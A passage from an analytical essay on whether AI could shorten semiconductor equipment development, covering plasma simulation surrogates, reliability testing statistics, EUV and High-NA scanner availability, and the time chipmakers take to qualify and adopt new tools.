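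Zou and colleagues measured how many simulations five kinds of neural network need to learn to predict the densities, voltage and electron temperature throughout an argon plasma from its voltage, pressure and frequency settings. In two dimensions, the best networks needed 100 simulations to get within 1% on average for settings well inside the range. Near the edges of the range, the best network needed 400. Each simulation took 3.8 hours on one processor core, so 100 would take about six hours on one of the team's 64-core computers. Computing power is hardly an obstacle for a plasma this simple, but other two-dimensional simulations take days each.

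The 1% is the difference between the network and the simulation. What matters to an engineer is the difference from the real plasma, which can be as large as the sum of two errors:

$$|\text{surrogate} - \text{reality}| \le |\text{surrogate} - \text{simulation}| + |\text{simulation} - \text{reality}|$$

More training examples from the simulation reduce only the first term on the right. If the simulation is wrong by a factor of two, as Park and colleagues' model was at the narrowest gap, a surrogate that matches it to within 1% is also wrong by about a factor of two. Zou and colleagues describe their error targets as convenient for comparing networks, not as standards for manufacturing.

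Another limit for toolmakers is that many plasma surrogates work for only one fixed reactor shape, as *AI4Plasma II* (2026) notes. These surrogates can help a chipmaker tune a recipe, but someone designing a new etcher needs to know what happens when the chamber changes. *AI4Plasma II* takes a first step toward this by training a surrogate on plasmas with different gaps between the plates.

AI can also help with missing inputs by getting more information from each measurement. In *Surrogate models to optimize plasma assisted atomic layer deposition*, Yanguas-Gil and Elam (2025) studied how long a plasma must act on a wafer to coat the inside of deep, narrow holes. That time depends on how quickly reactive atoms are lost on the surface, which engineers often don't know. A neural network predicted the necessary time to within 10% from the coatings left by two trials that were deliberately too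 short. It was trained and tested on simulated coatings, so results on real wafers may be worse. If the method works in a fab, two short trials could replace a longer search, without anyone measuring the surface reaction directly.

Calculating the missing rates is another possibility, and the faster electronic-structure calculations should help. They need to be very accurate, though. The rate of a reaction driven by heat depends on the energy barrier *E* that the atoms have to overcome:

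$$k = A\,e^{-E/k_B T}$$

At room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts in *E* changes the rate by a factor of almost 50. A GPU that runs the calculation 55 times faster makes it practical to study many more reactions, but the energies become more accurate only if researchers use the extra speed to run a better method.

### Is it enough to rank designs correctly?

An optimist can accept nearly all of this and still argue that engineers don't need exact predictions. A model is useful if they can use it to choose which of ten designs to build, because each poor design they rule out saves a round of building and testing.

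This is a good reply, and the etching work supports it. Park and colleagues write that earlier simulations were reliable only for trends but still led to new ways of controlling a plasma, some of which experimenters have since confirmed. Errors often cancel when two designs are compared. If a model overestimates both etch rates by 50%, it still ranks the designs correctly.

When the errors don't cancel, the result depends on how different the designs are. Suppose a model's errors for two designs are independent, with a typical size σ, and the designs really differ by δ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the model picks the better one is

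$$\Pr(\text{right order}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an error of 10%, the model picks the better of two designs that differ by 20% about 92% of the time. If they differ by 2%, it is right only 56% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. Early in a project, engineers choose between very different ideas, and a rough model can save them a lot of building. Near the end they are looking for gains of a few per cent, as the San Diego team probably was for much of its last six months of adjustments.

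Ranking the options correctly is also not always enough. In the neon experiment, the density of electrons rose with the gap in both the model and reality, so the model ranked the gaps correctly. But it exaggerated the improvement from the narrowest gap to the middle ones about twofold. That error matters because an etcher also has to produce the right depth, width and uniformity, and a change that helps one often harms another. An engineer has to know how large each effect is to judge whether such a trade-off is worth making.

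In the other two problems, models have sometimes failed even to rank options correctly. Two of the tin-plasma codes that didn't assume equilibrium showed purity rising steeply with temperature up to the top of the range, while two others showed almost no change, so an engineer deciding whether to make the plasma hotter would have got a different answer depending on the code. The theories of droplet shaping predicted that the sheet would curve the wrong way, and a model of mirror contamination that left out the hydrogen chemistry would have made a weaker source look better.

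So the number of rounds that simulation saves probably depends on the stage of the project. A tool might need ten rounds, five early ones to choose between very different designs and five late ones to refine the winner. If simulation replaces four of the early rounds but only one of the late ones, five rounds remain, and development is twice as fast if all the rounds are equally long. The gain would be smaller if the late rounds take longer, as they probably do, because engineers then run the machine for weeks to see what wears out.

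## Can a new tool's reliability be shown without running it for months?

A short test of many tools can show reliability against some kinds of failure. If a part is equally likely to fail at any moment, running ten tools for a week provides as much evidence as running one tool for ten weeks. But a week of running reveals almost nothing about a part that wears out after a year, however many tools are run. A new tool has parts of both kinds, and it usually also has design faults that nobody knows about until they stop the machine.

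### How the industry measures reliability

Toolmakers and chipmakers mostly use the definitions in E10, a standard that the industry association SEMI first published in 1986. E10 divides a tool's time into six states. A summary by the OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for exchanging industrial data, explains how these states add up to uptime and downtime. The hours in the table are invented and cover one week.

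| State | What is happening | Hours | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive | The tool is processing wafers | 112 | Uptime |
| Standby | The tool works but has no wafers to process | 12 | Uptime |
| Engineering | Engineers are running trials on a working tool | 10 | Uptime |
| Scheduled downtime | Technicians are doing planned maintenance | 14 | Downtime |
| Unscheduled downtime | The tool has failed | 20 | Downtime |
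| Non-scheduled time | The fab does not plan to use the tool | 0 | Neither |

Availability counts all uptime, including standby. In this week it was 134 hours out of 168, or 80%. The figure rises to 87% if the toolmaker leaves planned maintenance out of the total hours, and falls to 67% if a chipmaker counts only the hours spent on wafers. INFICON's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?* describes four ways to calculate availability, all consistent with E10, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows how it was calculated.

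The other main measure is MTBF, the mean time between failures. If planned maintenance is left aside, the two are related by

$$\text{availability} \approx \frac{\text{MTBF}}{\text{MTBF} + \text{MTTR}}$$

where MTTR is the mean time to repair. A toolmaker can therefore raise availability by making failures rarer or by making repairs faster. The difference matters for development time, because engineers can check a faster repair in a day.

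### Endurance runs and the zero-failure test

In an endurance run, engineers operate a tool or one of its modules continuously, under conditions close to production, and record every stop. A one-day run can show how fast a tool is, but not how often it will perform that well. In one such run in July 2014, a chipmaker's NXE:3300B scanner exposed 637 wafers in 24 hours, more than the 500 a day that customers had asked for by the end of that year. ASML's *Update on performance of NXE:3300B EUV system at customer site* (2014) called the result "only a single data point" and said it had to be repeated on more days and more machines. A second customer exposed about 600 wafers that September, according to ASML (2014). The caution was justified, because late that year ASML said its EUV tools were available only half the time, according to Semiconductor Digest's *TSMC commits to two tools for delivery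 next year*.

Toolmakers do their longer runs on separate modules, which they can start testing before the whole machine exists. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) reports that in June 2023 ASML had just built the first complete NXE:3800E and was still integrating it. ASML had already run the laser, the droplet generator and the source vessel for thousands of hours, and had put the top module, which carries the reticle, through more than 50 million cycles "without issue". If one cycle is one scan of the reticle, 50 million cycles equals about 99 days of non-stop exposure at 220 wafers an hour and 96 fields per wafer.

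How much does a run without failures prove? Suppose the failure rate is constant, so that an old tool is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. The chance that a tool with an MTBF of *M* hours gets through *T* hours without failing is then

$$P(\text{no failures}) = e^{-T/M}$$

To show with confidence *C* that the MTBF is at least *M*, the run must be long enough that a tool with exactly that MTBF would pass with a probability of only 1 − *C*. Setting the two equal and solving for *T* gives

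$$T = M \times \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{1-C}\right)$$

For an MTBF of 500 hours and 90% confidence, *T* is about 1,150 hours, or 48 days on one tool. Because the failure rate is constant, the hours can be split among tools, so ten tools need only about 5 days. By the same formula, 50 million trouble-free cycles of ASML's top module show an average of at least 22 million cycles between failures, or 43 days of exposure at full speed.

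The test is hard to pass. A tool whose true MTBF is exactly 500 hours will fail it nine times out of ten. For an even chance of passing, the true MTBF has to be about 1,660 hours, and for a 90% chance it has to be nearly 11,000 hours. Allowing one failure gives a reliable tool a better chance of passing but lengthens the test to about 1,950 tool-hours. The tool's design also has to stay the same throughout. If engineers change it halfway, they have to either justify counting the earlier hours or start again, and an AI that proposed improvements every day would worsen this problem.

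### Parts that wear out

A constant failure rate is a fair assumption for a machine with many parts of different ages that fail for unrelated reasons. It is a bad one for a seal that erodes or a filter that clogs. Engineers usually describe such parts with the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of failing by time *t* is

$$P(\text{failed by } t) = 1 - e^{-(t/\eta)^{\beta}}$$

Here η is the age by which 63% of the parts have failed, and β describes how the failures are spread over time. If β is 1, the failure rate is constant. The higher β is, the more the failures bunch together late in life.

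If a part with an η of one year and a β of 4 runs in ten tools for five weeks, the chance of seeing even one failure is less than one in a thousand. With an η of six months, the chance is still only about 1.3%, so engineers can hardly use this test to distinguish a part that lasts six months from one that lasts ten years.

Adding tools can make the result more misleading. A hundred tools would also almost certainly run for five weeks without a failure. An engineer who then used the constant-rate formula would conclude that the part's MTBF is more than four years, when nearly all the parts will fail within 18 months. A toolmaker would do better to run the test for longer, even if it could afford any number of tools. If the engineer knows that β is 4, showing an η of at least one year with 90% confidence takes about 27,000 tools for five weeks, 37 tools for six months, or three tools for a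 full year.

When a part wears gradually and visibly, a shorter test can be enough to estimate how long it will last. Chen, in *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, reports that by 2021 a collector mirror lost 10% of its reflectivity over 200 billion pulses, or about 46 days of continuous firing. Five weeks of firing would reveal a loss of 7 or 8%, enough to estimate when the mirror will need replacing. ASML tests pellicles in a similar way. Fomenkov (2019), in *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*, shows three pellicles after 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 wafers at 250 watts. Their transmission changed by about half a percentage point at most.

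Such projections require measurable wear and assume that it will continue at the same rate. But a bearing may run smoothly for 11 months and then break up within days.

### Accelerated life tests

Engineers can also try to make the part age faster. The simplest method is to use it more often. A toaster normally used for five minutes a day can get ten years of use in about two weeks by running continuously. This saves much less time with fab tools, because chipmakers already run them around the clock.

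The alternative is to raise the stress, for example the temperature, voltage or load. For a failure that depends on a chemical reaction driven by heat, the reaction-rate formula used for etching chemistry also gives the acceleration factor:

$$AF = \exp\!\left[\frac{E}{k_B}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}} - \frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right]$$

*E* is again the energy barrier, and the temperatures are in kelvins. If *E* is 0.7 electronvolts, a part that normally runs at 55°C ages about 78 times as fast at 125°C, so a test of less than five days can simulate a year of use. But if *E* is really 0.4 electronvolts, the part ages only about 12 times as fast, and the same test simulates about eight weeks of use. To find *E*, engineers have to age parts at several temperatures until they fail. AI could plan those tests well, and better calculations of the chemistry might narrow the range of possible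 values for *E* beforehand.

A more serious error occurs when stress adds a new kind of failure or suppresses the one that would happen in normal use, because the method assumes that stress only speeds that failure up. Tin whiskers, hair-thin crystals that grow out of tin plating and cause short circuits, are a well-known example. Engineers have blamed them for the loss of several satellites. They grow well at ordinary temperatures but poorly or not at all in strong heat, which relaxes the mechanical stresses that drive their growth. An engineer who bakes a circuit board to age it quickly may therefore find no whiskers and wrongly conclude that the board is safe.

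In the 1980s, General Electric ran about 600 units of a refrigerator compressor hot and hard to simulate years of use, and none failed. But compressors in customers' kitchens began failing after a year or so, and the company replaced about 1.1 million of them and took a $450 million charge. Technicians who took the test compressors apart had noticed discoloured windings and worn surfaces, but the programme's managers relied on the absence of failures. Better analysis could well have helped, because the tests had already produced evidence of the problem.

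Testing the EUV collector mirror this way could give misleading results, because raising the source's power, the obvious way to stress the mirror, also seems to help the hydrogen keep it clean. Fomenkov gives a loss of 0.6% per billion pulses for the NXE:3300B at 80 watts, 0.4% for the NXE:3350B at 125 watts and 0.15% for the NXE:3400B at 250 watts. ASML also improved the machines between models, so power does not explain the whole difference. Still, an engineer who used high power as the stress might have predicted a longer life than customers would get at low power.

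Accelerated tests work best when engineers already understand how a part fails, as with a familiar seal in a new position. They are least reliable for the new parts of a new kind of tool.

### Reliability growth

So far the design has stayed fixed. In development, engineers run the tool in order to find faults and remove them, and the MTBF rises as they do. In 1964 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, compared the failure records of several kinds of machinery, including aircraft generators and a jet engine. He found that the average MTBF rose roughly as a power of the total running time:

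$$M_{\text{average}}(T) = \frac{T}{N(T)} = K\,T^{a}$$

*N*(*T*) is the number of failures up to time *T*, *K* is a constant, and the exponent *a* measures how effectively the team fixes the causes of failures. The average includes all the early failures, so it understates how reliable the machine has become. The current MTBF is the average divided by 1 − *a*.

Larry Crow, at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), later turned Duane's rule into a statistical model, now known as Crow-AMSAA. It treats failures as random events that arrive at a falling rate,

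$$\text{failure rate at time } T = \lambda\,(1-a)\,T^{-a}$$

with λ equal to 1/*K*. This allows engineers to estimate *a* from a list of failure times and to put a margin of error on the result.

In either version, a tenfold gain in MTBF takes 10<sup>1/*a*</sup> times the running hours. That multiple is about 316 if *a* is 0.4 and about 46 if *a* is 0.6, which reliability engineers tend to regard as close to the best a determined programme achieves. Suppose a new tool has an MTBF of 50 hours after its first 1,000 tool-hours, and customers want 500. With ten tools running continuously, the team would reach that in about 3.6 years at *a* = 0.4 and about six and a half months at *a* = 0.6.

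The final demonstration is quick by comparison. With ten tools, a team could demonstrate an MTBF of 500 hours in five days, but only after building a tool good enough to pass. Finding the faults takes most of the time, and no statistical method removes that wait.

### EUV availability from 2014 to 2026

Nobody has published a failure log for EUV scanners that could be used to estimate *a*. Public availability figures exist, but they cover different sets of machines, are averaged over different periods and use different definitions. The later figures in the table are for High-NA scanners.

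| Date | Availability | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | 50% | EUV tools then in use |
| January 2016 | over 70% for most, over 80% for the best | Machines at customers, over four weeks |
| July 2018 | well above 85% | "A number of" NXE:3400Bs, over four weeks |
| December 2019 | about 75%, or 85% without upgrade time | Average over 13 weeks |
| April 2020 | 85%, and 90% for the best tenth | NXE:3400B average |
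| Mid-2021 | 75 to 95% | Range across machines |
| 2022 | a little under 90% | EUV tools at customers |
| Early 2025 | 85% | Intel's two High-NA machines |
| February 2026 | 80% | High-NA machines |
| July 2026 | 84% | All High-NA machines at customers |

The 2016 figure comes from *ASML confident of 2016 EUV goals* (2016), a report by the news site Optics.org, and the 2018 figure comes from De Maesschalck (2018), in *ASML: EUV systems getting easier to make*. The 2018 figure was for selected machines, while the 2019 figure, from Cutress (2019) in *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*, is an average, so the apparent fall in availability may not be real. Cutress explains that the gap of ten percentage points in 2019 arose because ASML was stopping machines to upgrade them.

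The average availability of ASML's EUV machines had reached 85% by 2020, and ASML wanted its next model to match the 95% of its older scanners (Jones, 2020, *SPIE 2020*). Two years later, SemiWiki still put the average at a little under 90%. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* lists the availability of installed standard EUV machines among the main aims of ASML's R&D in 2025, eight years after the first production-ready model reached customers.

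These figures allow a rough test of the growth model. If repairs take the same time, the hours of uptime per hour of downtime should rise in proportion to MTBF. That ratio was 5.7 at 85% availability and about 8 at 89%, a gain of around 40%. The total number of wafers exposed on EUV machines, a stand-in for running hours, rose from about 10 million to about 70 million. A 40% gain from seven times the running implies an *a* of only about 0.2. This estimate is probably too low, because new machines with new faults kept joining the fleet and ASML was also making all the machines faster. Still, the figures give no reason to think that EUV reliability improved unusually quickly with experience.

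Much of the improvement came from shorter stops. Jones names the droplet generator and the collector mirror as the largest causes of lost time on the NXE:3400B. The droplet generator's average run hardly seems to have grown: it was about 780 hours in late 2017, and Fomenkov reported more than 700 hours two years later. ASML designed the next model, the NXE:3400C, so that the tin could be refilled without removing the generator and technicians could reach the mirror through a door in the vessel. Replacing a mirror had taken 120 hours on the NXE:3300B and 28 on the NXE:3400B, and the new design was meant to reduce that to less than eight.

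If a machine needs this repair every 500 hours, cutting the repair from 28 hours to 8 raises availability from 94.7% to 98.4%. To get the same gain from a longer-lasting part, ASML would have had to raise the part's mean time between failures to 1,750 hours. Proving that with 90% confidence would take about 4,000 tool-hours without a failure, while a few trial replacements are enough to show that the repair takes 8 hours.

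High-NA machines became dependable sooner than the first EUV machines did. Patel and Koch (2025), in *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share*, report that Intel's first two High-NA machines ran at 85% "reliability" in early 2025, little more than a year after the first one shipped, and that this was far better than earlier systems at the same stage. One likely reason is that ASML built the standard and High-NA scanners from as many common modules as it could, which Maas and colleagues say was meant to reduce the risk of introducing the new machine. A module that has already run for years in other scanners keeps the reliability improvements made during that time.

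The lower figures for 2026 cover more machines, some of them a newer model, so they don't show that High-NA got worse. But Van Gerven writes that a High-NA scanner may be down for long periods even after a customer has accepted it, and that this downtime had prevented chipmakers from testing the scanners for production.

To get from July's 84% to its year-end target of 90%, ASML needs 1.7 times as much uptime per hour of downtime. With an *a* of 0.4 and no change in repair times, the machines' total running time would have to reach almost four times what it was in mid-July, when they had exposed 1.35 million wafers. Ten machines exposing their full 135 wafers an hour whenever they were up would have needed until early December to get there, and machines used partly for research expose fewer than that. So ASML is probably counting on shorter stops as well as fewer failures. This fits van Gerven's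 account that the company is trying to reduce planned downtime and unusually long interruptions.

### Which hours could AI save?

AI could help most by shortening repairs. Part of every repair is spent diagnosing the fault, and ASML's pilots with Mistral have already made diagnosis faster for some errors. AI could also help design machines that are quicker to repair. Both improvements raise availability within days, and engineers can check them almost immediately.

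AI could also raise the exponent *a*. In many programmes, engineers never find the cause of some failures, and some of their fixes don't work or cause new problems. A team that explained every failure and fixed it properly the first time would learn more from each running hour. In the example of ten tools, raising *a* from 0.4 to 0.6 saved about three years. It is less clear that AI could push *a* far beyond 0.6, because the common faults appear first, and once the team has removed them, the tool has to run for longer and longer before the next one appears.

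Finding faults before the first run could help just as much. If AI reviewed the design and compared it with the failure records of older tools, the new tool might start with an MTBF of 100 hours instead of 50. It would then need a fivefold gain instead of a tenfold one to reach 500 hours, and at *a* = 0.4 the ten tools would do that in under eight months instead of 3.6 years. The real saving would probably be smaller, because design reviews tend to catch the same faults that testing would have revealed early. The remaining faults would be rarer, so reliability would improve more slowly from there.

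Sensors could detect wear long before a part fails, for example when a droplet stream drifts by a few micrometres or a motor draws slightly more current each day. If an AI could read such signs reliably, engineers could replace some parts before they failed suddenly. Life tests would also be shorter, because engineers could measure more kinds of wear without waiting for a failure, as they already do with mirrors by measuring how much they dim. To learn which signs matter, the AI would need records of parts that ran until they failed. ASML has years of such records for its standard EUV machines, but nobody has them for a new kind of part.

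Reliability testing is hardest to speed up for rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 tool-hours will appear about once every six weeks, on average, across ten tools. Even if an AI then finds the cause and designs a fix in a minute, the tools have to run for about 23,000 tool-hours without the fault, or 96 days on ten tools, before the team can be 90% confident that the fix has made any difference. Testing can be much faster if engineers can cause the fault on purpose. For example, if the AI works out that the machine stops only when a valve closes during a particular step of a wafer exchange, the team can repeat that step a thousand times in an afternoon, with and without the fix.

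## Why do chipmakers take so long to accept a new tool?

A tool can run for weeks without a failure and still spoil wafers, so chipmakers test the chips it makes as well as the machine. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, told analysts in January 2025 that showing that a new platform is mature typically takes 12 to 18 months from the first shipment of production tools (van Gerven, 2025, *Shipment of ASML's high-NA tools to start "within a few months"*). Part of this time is physical, because a wafer takes weeks to get through a fab even if it never waits in a queue. The rest depends on how chipmakers choose to run the fab and how much evidence they require.

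### From delivery to customer approval

ASML normally assembles a scanner in its own factory, tests it, takes it apart and reassembles it in the customer's fab. Setting up an EUV scanner there takes roughly three or four months. The fab also has to make the tool safe to run. Under NY CREATES's *Equipment Commissioning Procedure*, written for a research site in New York, engineers first get electricity and less dangerous chemicals for troubleshooting, then the hazardous materials. The tool can receive final acceptance only after that.

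In the acceptance tests, the customer checks under fab-like conditions that the machine meets the contract. Van Gerven (2025) reports in *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner* that the checks on this scanner included an overlay of 0.7 nanometres. By the time of these tests, the toolmaker has usually received most of its money. Under Applied Materials' standard terms (2025), the last 10% of the price is due at final acceptance or 90 days after shipment, whichever comes first.

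A new tool must meet its own specification and also match the fab's other tools of the same kind. One scanner may print a layer and another the layer above it, and the two patterns have to line up. ASML (2023) allows a mismatch of at most 1.1 nanometres between two NXE:3600D scanners, down from 1.5 nanometres for the previous model. If scanners match poorly, the fab has to send each wafer back to the same one for its critical layers, and the wafer waits whenever that scanner is busy.

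Engineers then run test wafers to find out, within hours or days, whether the tool adds particles or deposits a film of the wrong thickness. Next, they test the tool on lots, the batches of typically 25 wafers that travel through a fab together. They often split a lot, sending half through the new tool and half through an old one, so that everything else stays the same. If the results agree, the fab puts full production lots through the new tool.

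The evidence a fab requires depends on what could go wrong. *Evaluation of Continuous Batch Processing for Vertical Diffusion Furnaces* (Fong, 1998) describes Intel's rules for changing a running process. If engineers thought a change was unlikely to affect yield or reliability, measurements taken during processing were enough. If it might lower the yield, they needed yield or electrical data from finished wafers. If it might make chips fail early, they had to show with end-of-line tests that it did not. Some changes also needed a production pilot of around 30 days, and Intel finished and sold the chips from it. Committees reviewed more than 75 proposed changes a week. The rules are old, but a new kind of tool is a bigger change than most of the ones Fong describes.

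Chips that work on the first day can still fail within a year, so the chipmaker also tests their reliability. According to *Qualifying a New Process or Product*, it normally samples several production lots to cover the ordinary variation between them. A common test runs the chips at high temperature and voltage for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Finally, the companies that buy the chips may want to approve the change, which can mean testing samples themselves and sending auditors to the fab.

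### Why one lot takes months

ASML's figure of up to six months for turning a wafer into finished chips is mostly waiting. Take a process with 1,000 steps that average half an hour each, including transport. A wafer that never waited would finish in 500 hours, or three weeks. But fabs keep their expensive tools busy, and a busy tool has a queue. If lots arrive at random and processing times vary randomly too, the average time a lot spends at a single tool, waiting included, is

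$$t = \frac{p}{1-u}$$

where *p* is the average processing time and *u* is the share of time the tool is busy. At 85%, a lot spends 6.7 times its processing time there. If every step were like this, the three weeks would become about four and a half months.

Wafers spend much less time at two interchangeable tools that share a queue. The formula becomes *p*/(1 − *u*²), which gives 3.6 times the processing time at the same 85% utilization, or two and a half months for the whole process. Fabs lose some of this benefit because they approve recipes for one tool at a time. According to INFICON's *The Impact of Tool Qualification on Cycle Time*, this protects yield but splits the tools into smaller groups, so wafers wait longer, and the first tool of a new kind starts in a group by itself.

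Defects delay acceptance most when they appear only in tests of the finished chips. If each trip through the fab takes three months, four such corrections in a row take a year, and every lot started in the meantime may have the same defect. When inspection finds a defect right after the step that caused it, engineers can try a fix within days. They can also avoid some of the delay by putting simple test structures on the wafer, such as capacitors and long metal lines, and measuring them after a few dozen steps.

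The table separates the time that a fab can't avoid from the time it could save by acting differently.

| Stage | Usual time | Unavoidable | Matter of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation and acceptance | 3 to 4 months for an EUV scanner | Assembly and alignment | Testing the machine twice, at the factory and in the fab |
| One lot's trip through the fab | up to 6 months | 3 weeks in the example | Queues, which depend on how busy the fab keeps its tools |
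| Production pilot | about 30 days at Intel in 1998 | Enough running for a fault to appear | How rare a fault the fab wants to rule out |
| Product reliability | about 6 weeks | Ageing of the chips under stress | Length of the test |
| Committees and customers | varies | Almost nothing | Nearly all of it |

If everything worked the first time and the test lot never had to wait behind other lots, three months of installation, three weeks of processing and six weeks of reliability tests would take about five months in total. That is roughly a third of Fouquet's 12 to 18 months. Intel finished acceptance testing of its EXE:5200B in December 2025, and seven months later ASML reported that Intel was selling processors with some layers printed by High-NA machines. But Intel had been practising on older High-NA machines since 2024, so it did not go from no High-NA experience to selling these processors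 in seven months.

Intel's practice period also shows that a fab can remove some waits by changing the order of the work. Engineers normally print wafers on the new scanner to calibrate the software that corrects the reticle patterns, and then have the reticles made. Patel and Koch say this takes many months after acceptance. Intel calibrated the software before it had a High-NA scanner, using simulation and exposures on standard EUV machines, so the reticles were ready when the scanner was, with almost no wait. ASML and Intel also skipped the factory assembly of the first machine and tested it for the first time in Intel's fab, which Patel and Koch call unheard of for a new scanner technology.

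### What a bad month costs

Chipmakers could take more such shortcuts, but waiting usually makes more financial sense. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fab finishes 50,000 leading-edge wafers a month and sells them for $20,000 each, or $1 billion a month in total. A better tool would save it $50 a wafer. Adopting the tool a quarter earlier would save $50 on 150,000 wafers, or $7.5 million. But if the tool also spoiled 1% of the chips for a single month, the fab would lose $10 million, more than the quarter's saving.

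A defect that appears late costs far more. Suppose the tool has a fault that spoils 5% of the chips, and the fab learns of it only after three months, when the first affected wafers reach the final test. By then 150,000 wafers have been through the tool, and the loss is 5% of $3 billion, or $150 million. Early adoption pays only if the chance of such a fault is below

$$p^{*} = \frac{\text{saving from adopting early}}{\text{loss if the tool is faulty}} = \frac{7.5}{150} = 5\%$$

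An engineer who is 90% sure that the tool is fine should therefore keep testing if another quarter of tests would settle the question. The fab can cut the possible loss to $3 million by sending only 2% of its wafers through the tool. This is why pilots are small, but a small pilot takes longer to reveal a rare fault.

The example leaves out customers who go elsewhere after a failed delivery. It also assumes that the better tool only lowers costs. The answer would be quite different if the tool let the fab make more chips, or chips nobody else can make.

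### Copy Exactly

Intel turned this caution into a policy called Copy Exactly, which required its factories to use the same machines and recipes. In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a recording from Stanford, Intel's former chief executive Craig Barrett says the factories even had the same paint and tiles. He says the policy "drives a lot of our people nuts" because engineers would like to adjust the machines in their own factory.

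Intel used to let factory engineers choose newer machines and improve the recipes when their factory took over a process from the development site. *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (Gasser, 1998) reports, based on Intel's one-micron generation of chips, that this uncontrolled innovation could limit output. In the next generation, a reliability problem delayed a new factory and a new product by three months, and yields took about a year to catch up.

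Copying an existing factory prevents long searches for the cause of low yield. When a new factory differs from the old one in 50 ways and its yield is low, any of those differences could be the cause, or two of them together. Some are hard to suspect. The length of a cooling hose, for example, once had a catastrophic effect. After Intel copied its half-micron process in full, engineers found a subtle fault in the metal wiring. Because they had only a few differences to check, they traced it within a week to a typing error in a recipe.

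Under Copy Exactly, a toolmaker's improved machine has to enter through Intel's development line before the factories can have it. The policy was not meant to cover the development of a new process, when engineers are supposed to experiment, so the easiest time to introduce a new kind of tool is while the chipmaker is developing its next generation of chips. A tool that arrives six months after the main choices are made may have to wait for the following generation. AI that shortened a toolmaker's work by six months would therefore sometimes save a full generation, if it got the tool ready before those choices were made, but at other times it would save nothing.

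### Intel, Samsung and TSMC on High-NA

The three largest leading-edge chipmakers have all seen what High-NA can do, but their schedules for starting to use it in volume differ by up to four years. Intel already uses it in volume. Samsung plans to use it for memory chips by 2028, according to ASML (2026), and SK Hynix is aiming for the same year. TSMC intends to start in 2030.

Cost explains much of the gap. Patel and Koch report IBM's finding that one High-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as one standard EUV exposure, so it saves money where it replaces three exposures but not where it replaces two. On one of Intel's wiring layers, a single High-NA exposure replaces three standard ones and shortens a sequence of more than 40 steps. Intel's next process has only a few such layers out of roughly 100. Intel also wanted to learn before its competitors did.

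TSMC's A14 chips, due in 2028, don't need High-NA EUV machines because the company found other ways to keep the number of manufacturing steps down (van Gerven, 2025, *TSMC skips high-NA for A14*). In April 2026 TSMC said it would hold off on High-NA through 2029 to save money, because each machine costs more than €350 million (The Edge Singapore). TSMC executive Kevin Zhang said the company would adopt High-NA when it brought a "meaningful, measurable benefit", and that its engineers kept finding ways to extend the life of current EUV machines (Wccftech, *TSMC Maps Out A13 "1.3nm" & A12 "1.2nm" Nodes For 2029*).

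The 2030 date is therefore weak evidence of how long High-NA takes to qualify. AI could also slow the adoption of new tools by making process engineers much better at getting fine patterns out of old scanners. A new scanner would then have to offer more to be worth buying. Improvements in deep-ultraviolet printing similarly made EUV less urgent.

High-NA has another drawback for TSMC, whose customers include the designers of the largest AI chips. A High-NA scanner exposes only about half the area that a standard scanner can expose at once. TSMC would have to stitch together two exposures to make the biggest data-centre processors, which measure around 800 square millimetres. This takes longer and puts a seam in the chip. Memory chips are small enough to avoid the problem, which probably helps explain why Samsung and SK Hynix plan to start using High-NA sooner.

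The remedy is a reticle (also called a mask) twice as large. ASML's chief technology officer expects it to raise the scanners' productivity by 40%, according to TNW's *TSMC backs ASML's plan for bigger masks*. On 8 September 2026, ASML issued joint statements with Intel, TSMC and Samsung supporting the change, but only the one with TSMC included a schedule (Chen, 2026, *ASML lines up Intel, TSMC and Samsung behind 12-inch masks*). The schedule calls for a pilot line for the larger reticles by 2031 and scanners ready for production by 2033.

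Seven years is a long time for a change that needs no new physics. The industry has used the present size since the 1980s, so the makers of blank plates, pattern writers, cleaning machines, inspection tools and handling robots all have to redesign their products. Each wants to know that the others will do the same. Patel and Koch compare the change to a move to larger wafers. The industry tried to move from 300 to 450 millimetre wafers about ten years ago and gave up. The September agreement is a first step towards getting all the equipment and materials makers to commit.

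### Scanners that no fab wants to run

Toolmakers need data from chipmakers as well as orders, because only a fab running real wafers produces the data that shows what to improve. A toolmaker can't make up for missing data by adding engineers. ASML had chipmakers as partners for EUV, and TSMC's head of EUV described TSMC and ASML as "one team", according to AI Futures Project.

Chinese lithography toolmakers have had much less of this help. SMEE, the oldest of them, has sold hardly any of its scanners for 90-nanometre chips. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics, not industrial engineers, had checked the domestic equipment. He called it "only theoretically usable" and said no chipmaker had dared to switch it on in a fab. A Chinese fab that can get an ASML scanner earns more with it than with a domestic one, so the domestic scanner stays unproven and the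 next fab has the same reason to refuse it.

Export controls are weakening that reason. Chinese fabs that can't buy foreign etchers, deposition tools and cleaning machines have been buying domestic ones in large numbers. Domestic lithography tools lag behind these. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has been testing a scanner from a newer company, Yuliangsheng. In September 2026 the Financial Times still described China's advanced deep-ultraviolet scanners as on trial at SMIC and Huawei, according to *중은 EUV도 막혔는데…삼성·TSMC·인텔, ASML과 '초격차'* (박 and 황, 2026).

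The quality of the partner fab matters too. AI Futures Project points out that a less experienced fab may not be able to tell whether the scanner or another step caused a bad wafer. If its yields are already low, it also has fewer good wafers to learn from. AI might help with the diagnosis, but only once the fab is running the scanner.

### Shorter rounds and fewer of them

AI could shorten qualification in several ways, but the most obvious one, using fewer test wafers, would save little time. Say that yield varies between wafers with a standard deviation σ of 5 percentage points, and engineers want to detect a difference δ of 1 point between two tools. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of wafers each tool must process:

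$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 = 400$$

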